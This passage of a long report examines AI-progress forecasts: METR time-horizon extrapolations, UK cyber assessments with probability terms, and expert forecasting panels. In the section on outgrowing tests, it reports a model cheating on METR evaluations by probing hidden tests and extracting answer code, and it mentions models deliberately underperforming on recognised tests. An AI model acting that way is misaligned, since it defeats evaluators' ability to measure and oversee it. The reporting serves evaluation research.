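where t is the time the task takes people, H is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.8. On that curve it would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute, if the curve held that far down. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

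On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system completes each two-hour task half the time. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The human times contain errors in both directions. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the work takes, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have. But it counts only successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including failed human attempts raises the horizons of AI systems by 28% to 47%.

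### The sum to the end of 2030

GO-Science cites METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for February 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double about 8.3 times in the 58 months to December 2030 and reach roughly 3,700 hours, which is slightly under two years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. If it doubles every four months, it will double 14.5 times and reach about 278,000 hours, or 139 working years. The two ends of the panel's range therefore differ by a factor of about 74 by the end of 2030.

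| Length of task | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Four working weeks (160 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The panel's claim about days and weeks hardly depends on which rate is right, since at both rates AI can do tasks that take a working week within about a year of February 2026. Five years ahead, the rate matters more than anything else in the calculation, because the number of doublings is an exponent.

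Rounding the doubling times to whole months made the spread five times wider. The unrounded figures in the panel's chart, 4.6 and 6.6 months, give about 75,000 and 5,300 hours, which differ by a factor of 14.

An error in the starting value would change the dates far less. ErnestScribbler estimates that a large systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift each date in the table by five to eight months. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which moves the dates by only one or two months.

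Nobody could be timed on a task of 278,000 hours, because a 40-year working life contains only about 80,000. METR also doesn't count work as one long task if people could easily divide it among themselves. For example, it treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A project of 139 working years would need a team, and the time would depend on how the team split the work. At the faster rate, the horizon passes 80,000 hours in about May 2030, after which METR's method could not measure it. The OECD may have made the better choice by reporting only "more than a month" for its fastest scenario.

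### Extending compute instead

Training compute is easier to extrapolate than task length because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, estimated that compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that rate held from 2023, the largest runs would use 64 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and about 16,000 times as much in 2030.

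The 2026 edition uses fivefold annual growth, which gives 125 times by 2026 and 78,000 times by 2030. Raising the annual rate from fourfold to fivefold makes the 2030 result nearly five times as large, a small difference compared with the 74-fold spread in task lengths.

Both editions also checked whether the trend could realistically continue by comparing it with forecasts of chips, power, data and money. The UN panel did no similar check for task lengths. Even a correct projection of training runs would not show what the resulting models could do.

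The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that the length of tasks AI can complete at 80% success has been doubling about every seven months. If this trend continues from GPT-5's 25 minutes in autumn 2025 until mid-2030, task length doubles eight times and reaches 107 hours, or less than three working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues used the same doubling time and period but a 50% success rate, and arrived at 576 hours. An official comparing the two documents on what AI can do in 2030 could mistake this fivefold gap for a disagreement, when it comes from the different success rates.

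### If the trend breaks

The words "if this rate continues" allow for a change in the growth rate. METR extends an exponential curve because it fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. That is a sound reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that a good exponential fit isn't evidence against one.

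The best recent evidence on the near future covers one company and one year, while the extrapolation to December 2030 requires current trends to continue for nearly five years. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR added that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of those obstacles had changed several times during the study.

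Progress could also outpace the trend. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note on its limitations, published by METR (2026), that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. That is faster than the fast end of the panel's range. METR attributed roughly 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in developing AI, though it called that number very uncertain. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

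Some apparent changes in the rate of progress come from changes in the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 58 months, that difference alone makes the projection about seven times as high.

Testing this caveat fully requires waiting, but part of it can be checked now. ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias remains unchecked. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth rate could be wrong. METR could settle this now with data that ErnestScribbler has requested.

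### When systems outgrow the test

By the middle of 2026, METR's measure was failing as a test of the trend. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, which contains few very long ones. The slower rate gives 3,700 hours for 2030, more than 200 times that limit.

Measurements can become very unreliable near the limit of what a test can measure, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's time horizon estimate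 for the model depends on how it counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most at this level.

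METR concluded from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from "the long-term trend in AI capabilities" that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable when a company needs an assessment, but citing the judgement later as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

Even the standard result couldn't have distinguished the panel's two rates. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon in June would be about 18 hours with seven-month doubling and 24 hours with four-month doubling, and the interval from 5 to 40 hours contains both. That interval spans a factor of eight, and the two paths won't be that far apart until mid-2028, so a single measurement with this much error would do little to distinguish them before then. A trend fitted to many models is more precise, which is how METR could detect the faster growth since 2024.

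Longer tasks would make it possible to measure longer time horizons, and Kinniment and colleagues added some in November 2026. But the expense grows quickly, since timing three people on one 160-hour task takes 480 hours of paid skilled work, and a test set needs dozens of tasks. METR can save money by asking experts to estimate the times, but the horizon then depends partly on guesses about how long people would take. Longer tasks don't solve the other problems on the UN panel's list, such as models that recognise tests and may deliberately do worse on them.

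### If software tasks don't stand for other work

The panel refers carefully to "certain software tasks", but later in the same paragraph it concludes that agents "therefore carry significant implications across all industries". Its other examples are chemistry laboratories and the screening of scientific papers, so it needs some evidence that the software trend holds in other industries.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for work other than software, including driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, though much of the data was less reliable than METR's own. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in one occupation and days in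 another.

Software may be a favourable case because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check them. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even within software, agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

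Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, calling the tasks contrived and the sample of people exceedingly small and biased. The first complaint concerns how far the results apply, and METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The complaint about the sample is more serious, because all the other results depend on how long people took to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler's checks suggest that a poor sample could shift the level a lot, but would change the growth rate only if the bias differed between easy and hard tasks.

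This caveat is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can already measure work other than software. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks is an early attempt. A government could commission the same test for a particular occupation by having researchers collect typical tasks, time experienced staff on them, and repeat the measurement with each new generation of models. Two or three rounds would show whether that occupation's trend resembles the one for software.

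### From ability to use

An AI agent that can do a month's work may still do none of it if nobody has given it access to the right files or if the law requires a person to sign. The panel leaves this caveat out of its projection but discusses it at length in its chapter on the economy, where it says that results depend on both how capable the most advanced systems are and how quickly they are adopted. Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors.

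Better forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete would remove little of the uncertainty about its economic effects. The panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters about American productivity up to 2030. The vast majority of their disagreement remained when they assumed the same AI progress, because they disagreed mainly about how a given level of AI ability would affect the economy.

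Early evidence on how AI affects jobs is inconclusive. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel thinks the contrast suggests that institutions matter, but the studies also cover different groups of workers.

The caveat about use is also the hardest to test, because it can explain almost any result. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend on data, training and reorganisation, and output rises only later. Weak effects today are compatible with large effects in future, as the panel points out, but they are equally compatible with small ones. To tell which is more likely, researchers would have to compare firms that have made these investments with firms that haven't. They would need both the better national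 statistics and the access to AI developers' data that the panel asks for. If the firms that had reorganised still showed no gains after several years, delay would no longer be a good explanation for the weak effects.

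## British cyber assessments that state a trend or a likelihood

The UN panel extended a trend without saying how likely it was to continue. Two British bodies make more definite forecasts, but only about computer security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes outlooks covering about the next two years and attaches a term such as "highly likely" to most of its judgements. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, estimates how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer cyber tasks. Both have published long enough for readers to compare their expectations with what happened.

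### Seven terms with percentages

The NCSC takes its likelihood terms from the probability yardstick, a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for these analysts, and its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range for each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
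| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words instead of numbers because they rarely have quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. The scale also discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but make no definite claim. The OECD doesn't define "plausible", which could cover every term from "remote chance" to "likely".

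The bands are about five percentage points apart, so an analyst who puts a chance at 22% has to round it. "Realistic possibility" is probably the easiest term to misread, because on the yardstick it means slightly less likely than not, while in ordinary speech it can describe anything that isn't far-fetched.

PHIA treats confidence as separate from likelihood. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigour of their analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. New information could easily overturn a judgement of "unlikely" made with low confidence. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* mixed the two ideas when it gave a British cyber forecast "95–100% confidence", since that range is the yardstick's likelihood band for "almost certain". The NCSC's public assessments of 2024 and 2025 contain no confidence ratings,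 which would have been useful to readers because AI changes so fast.

In its analytical standards, PHIA (2025) also asks that each judgement contain a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe, so that evidence can contradict it. It asks analysts to explain how their key judgements differ from those they published before.

### The 2024 assessment

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers mainly to deceive people, for example with convincing fake emails. It judged more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 and "highly likely" to stay restricted to attackers with good data, expertise and money. These judgements assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, an assumption the NCSC said should stay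 under review.

In its annual review for that year, NCSC (2024) reported that the main judgement was coming true, with criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. But the agency was confirming its own forecast, and its press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, did so in almost the same words as the January assessment.

Incident counts are a more independent but weak check. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, records that the NCSC's 2025 review classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant. The figures don't show how many involved attackers using AI. According to TechRound, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, later said that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed "fairly steady". That doesn't refute the forecast, because AI may have increased smaller attacks, or defenders may have used it to stop some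 of the serious ones. The NCSC had not said which measure of volume it meant, so almost any count would have been compatible with its forecast.

### The 2025 assessment

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from finding and exploiting flaws in software. Sixteen months earlier, the agency had emphasised the use of AI to deceive people. It had expected AI to give only limited help with software flaws, and only to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC says the newer assessment builds on the older one, but it doesn't provide the list of changed judgements that PHIA's standards call for.

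Of the six key judgements, four are "almost certain" and a fifth is "highly likely". Some could hardly have been wrong, such as the judgement that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is close to true by definition. PHIA's standards warn against such truisms. The agency took a greater risk later in the text by judging that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to 2027 and that skilled people would have to remain involved. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

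Later evidence supports the judgement that AI hacking tools would reach more people. In July 2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The NCSC had also been almost certain that attackers would exploit known flaws faster. In May 2026 it told organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent software updates, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). The NCSC was again the source of both the forecast and the evidence for it.

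A harder test of the judgement about automated attacks came on 1 December 2026, when AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

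This doesn't show that the NCSC was wrong. Its judgement concerned real-world attacks, whereas AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a network with no human defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. Even a real attack of this kind wouldn't prove the judgement wrong, because events rated "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year.

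The reason behind the judgement has nevertheless become much weaker, because the models did not need the skilled people the NCSC had thought necessary. The agency responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the agency advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include any analysis based on the NCSC's own 2025 outlook.

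### Judgements to 2028

The NCSC extended its outlook on the threat to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published that autumn. Its annual review called a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on the country's critical infrastructure "highly likely" by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* adds that the NCSC thought Russia and China "highly likely" to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by then.

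The ransomware judgement is easier to check than most of the earlier ones because the NCSC specified an event, a target, a date and a probability. If 2028 ends without such an attack, an outcome the NCSC gave a 10% to 20% chance will have occurred. The agency would still need to define "AI-powered malware". The attack is close to certain if the term includes any malicious program that AI helped to write, but less so if it includes only programs that use an AI model while they run. The judgement about Russia and China is much harder to check, because outsiders don't know how routinely either country uses AI now.

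Horne said at the launch of the review that the coming rise in incidents was not because AI had "invented new ways to attack us". The NCSC had similarly judged in 2025 that AI would highly likely improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, a week after Horne's speech. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the models carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen before. Horne was talking about real incidents, so he may still have been right, but the assumption about new techniques now needs review, as does the one the NCSC made in 2024 about breakthroughs.

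### What happens to the terms when others repeat them

The yardstick's terms convey a probability only if people who quote an assessment keep them. In 2025, the NCSC was almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. In its press release, the NCSC wrote that the tools "are set to" do so. Tech Monitor wrote that they "will likely" do so, which on the yardstick lowers the probability from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, dropped the term and said that AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and more intense.

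Errors can overstate a likelihood as well as understate it. The NCSC's own headline for its 2026 review, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which omits the 10% to 20% chance that a "highly likely" attack doesn't happen.

Joint statements are also hard to compare with British assessments. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance thought advanced AI "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months. In 2024 the NCSC had already called an increase "almost certain". The different wording probably reflects a different group of writers and a shorter forecast period, but a reader who applied the yardstick to both would conclude that the threat had become less certain.

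### The Turing Institute's "realistic possibility"

In September 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities at almost all important cognitive tasks, would emerge within five years. On the yardstick, the phrase would mean a 40% to 50% chance by September 2031. The outcome is something like GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, though the institute's forecast allows over a year longer for it to happen.

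There is no sign that the Turing Institute was using the yardstick. NDTV's account mentions neither the yardstick nor a percentage, and the institute is a research body, not an intelligence agency that works to PHIA's standards. Without a definition, it is safest to read the phrase as ordinary English, meaning that the institute takes the prospect seriously. An official who knows the yardstick could easily read it as a probability and put a figure of over 40% in a briefing.

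NDTV also applied the phrase to a different event. Its article opens by reporting a realistic possibility that people might lose control of superintelligent machines within five years, but the sentence it quotes from the institute is only about such machines emerging. Losing control of them requires a further step, so it can't be more likely than their emergence.

### The doubling time for cyber tasks

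AISI measures progress with time horizons, as METR does. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so progress might have been faster. It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

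AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute lowered its estimate of the doubling time in February. It calculated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both the earlier trend and the February one. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

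The period AISI chose may explain some of the drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* begins in early 2023. The February estimate begins in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, so it leaves out the earlier, slower progress. AISI had also begun to time human experts on over a third of its tasks, whereas the earlier figures relied on experts' guesses. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, so the faster estimate doesn't seem to depend on any one model. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results.

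By May, the tests were becoming too easy for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Its figures therefore understate what the models can do by an unknown amount.

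AISI made its strongest statement about the trend in December 2026, when it announced the Zero Energy result. It wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities since April would slow down, which is weaker than evidence that the acceleration will continue. Zero Energy is scored only as pass or fail, so it can't produce a doubling time to compare with the earlier ones. The evidence for an acceleration is that models went from taking over a weakly defended network in April to a well-defended one by November. That is a large step in seven months, but AISI has no scale for measuring it.

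### What a commitment gains and costs

Probabilities let a government compare threats. Civil servants who compile the national risk register use the yardstick to turn judgements about malicious attacks into percentages. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they can then plot these attacks on the same chart as non-malicious risks. They couldn't do this with the cyberattack campaigns in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, because it has no assigned likelihood.

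Even a rough probability can settle a decision. The minister's £100 million programme was worth funding if the chance of extremely rapid progress was above 10%. Given the yardstick term "remote chance", she would have rejected the programme, and given "unlikely" or any higher term, she would have funded it. Only "highly unlikely", which starts at about 10%, would have left her near the threshold.

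The probability applies only to the event described. The NCSC's "highly likely" refers to an attack somewhere in Britain's critical infrastructure, which covers 13 sectors. If criminals attacked one of a hypothetical 500 equally exposed operators, each operator's chance of being attacked would be 0.2%. A hospital manager who read "highly likely" as her own hospital's risk would overspend on this threat.

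An advantage of a measured trend is that new data can quickly show it to be wrong. AISI replaced its eight-month estimate after about three months, while nothing that happens before 2028 could contradict the dated slowdown in GO-Science's scenarios. But people may already have made plans using the old figure. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. After two years, that length would grow to about two hours if it doubled every eight months, and to more than nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. A security team that had prepared for two-hour tasks would be badly unprepared for nine-hour ones, although AISI had warned that its trend wasn't a prediction.

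AISI was surprised by the pace of progress despite having better data. According to Engadget, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already told reporters in May that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", according to longform.social. Zero Energy took five months to build. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, it would have doubled before the test was ready.

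The NCSC is more exposed to this problem because it publishes less often. About eighteen months passed between its 2025 and 2026 outlooks. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time had held throughout, the length of cyber tasks that AI could do would have grown about fourteenfold in that time, while the published judgement remained "unlikely". More frequent editions would help, but the agency could also say in advance what evidence would change its judgement. Under PHIA's standards, analysts should identify such indicators where appropriate, but the 2025 assessment gives none for automated attacks. A model taking over a well-defended test network without help would have been an obvious choice.

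## Expert panels that put probabilities on AI progress

The NCSC's forecasts come from one agency, which has mostly checked them itself. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects numerical forecasts from hundreds of people outside government, rewards accuracy and publishes how much they disagree. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and FRI plans to survey it every month for at least three years. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* includes LEAP forecasts. *AI 2027*, a story about the near future published in April 2025, instead follows one detailed path, and its five writers later graded themselves on it.

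### How the panel works

FRI wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult. It listed about 4,000 of them: highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. According to Murphy and colleagues, 280 of those listed completed a survey, and recommendations from invited experts helped bring the total to 339.

Because so few people take part, those who answer may differ from those who don't. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Respondents were also less likely to work for a leading AI company (8%, compared with 18% of those invited). FRI therefore weights the answers so that the panel resembles the invited group in age, experience, employer and several other traits. The weighting hardly changed the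 main results, but it can't correct for traits that FRI didn't record.

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

Each survey has five or six questions. FRI supplies recent figures and states in advance how it will determine the answer. For example, to find driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips, it will use companies' financial reports or, failing those, ask at least three experts from outside the panel. Participants give a probability for an event and usually three values for a quantity, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Everyone receives a fee, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy, using scoring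 rules under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule.

FRI usually combines the answers by taking the median of everyone's middle value. It also fits a curve to each person's three values and merges the curves into one distribution. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median is 18%, and the middle half of the merged distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The merged distribution shows how much uncertainty there is among the experts, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues note that even if each person's ranges contain the result as often as they should, the merged ranges may not.

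### Three worlds for 2030

In the first survey, FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The scenarios cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same time, and if the system is about as reliable as a professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
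| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept, with normal editing | Novels that could win major prizes |
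| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Can go wherever a human driver can | 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Slow, and need occasional help | As fast as most people in any American home | Faster than most people in any home, and able to fix the plumbing |

FRI then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match. It reports averages for this question because, unlike medians, they always add up to 100% when each person's answers do. Moderate progress had the highest average in all three groups, and the experts' average for slow progress was 28%. The groups differed most about rapid progress.

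| Group | Average for rapid progress | Middle half of answers | Highest tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% | 50% or more |
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% | 35% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12% to 35% | 50% or more |

Murphy and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7% for the experts' average. That interval shows how precisely FRI has measured the average, not how closely the experts agree. A quarter of them answered 10% or less and another quarter 30% or more. One called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought it essentially described AGI, for which they gave a median date of 2030.

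The experts' written reasons help explain the spread. Those who expected rapid progress cited the growth in METR's time horizons and the possibility that AI would improve itself. Those who expected slow progress cited energy, data and unreliable systems. Many on both sides doubted that robots would keep up. This makes the question hard to answer, because each scenario covers both software and robots. An expert who expects excellent AI programmers but clumsy robots has to decide which matters more, so two people with identical expectations could choose different scenarios.

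The answers are also estimates of what share of panellists will choose each scenario, not of how probable each scenario is. FRI has since revised its report on this point, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be far from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she sees a 5% chance of very fast progress and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. Her honest answer is then 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 15%, or about 17%. Asking for expected shares inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, and the effect grows the more the panel is likely to split.

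The result will also depend on who votes in December 2030. FRI told participants that 40% of the panel were computer scientists, but computer scientists were only 22% of those who had answered by the third survey. This may not matter much, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

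### The panel's record so far

Most of the panel's questions will not have answers until 2027 or later, but some early comparisons are possible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's fourth survey, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. A model has already scored 33%, more than twice the forecast, on an earlier set of problems. That set may have been easier, or the model may have seen some of its problems in training, so this result doesn't formally disprove the forecast.

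Forecasts of METR's time horizons can be compared more directly with results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked participants to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

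The public's median forecast was therefore too low before the survey closed, and most of the growth that experts expected over more than eight months had happened in 18 days. Later results can hardly lower the answer, because the question is about the longest horizon of the year. They are also harder to use, since METR didn't consider any of its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what 1.5 hours would grow to if the horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the rate AISI has calculated from METR's data, it would reach about six hours by December. The panel seems to have extended the older, slower trend.

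Its longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Even if task length doubled only every seven months from Mythos Preview's result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts could still be right if progress stalls soon, but they would need a reason to expect that.

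The experts may also have underestimated investment. In the panel's first year, the median expert forecast that private investment in AI would reach $260 billion worldwide by 2030, twice the 2024 level. GO-Science reports that external funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025 alone. If the two measures cover roughly the same money, which they may not, investment passed the 2030 forecast five years early.

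Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament had also proved too low on three benchmarks. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than others did, despite their strong record on geopolitical questions.

Other forecasters have overestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who made predictions for 2025 expected higher benchmark scores than AI achieved. The article advises them not to change their views much, since a test score is only a proxy for progress towards human-level AI. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who registered her predictions in December 2024, found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate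 AI depends on the year and on what they are forecasting.

### One story, written to be accurate

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses its own models to speed up its research. During 2027, its AI systems advance from automating all coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

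This differs from the OECD's and GO-Science's scenarios because the writers said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They wanted to be specific enough for others to check years later who had been right. They also acknowledged that they were describing one of many possible futures.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when they were unlikely.

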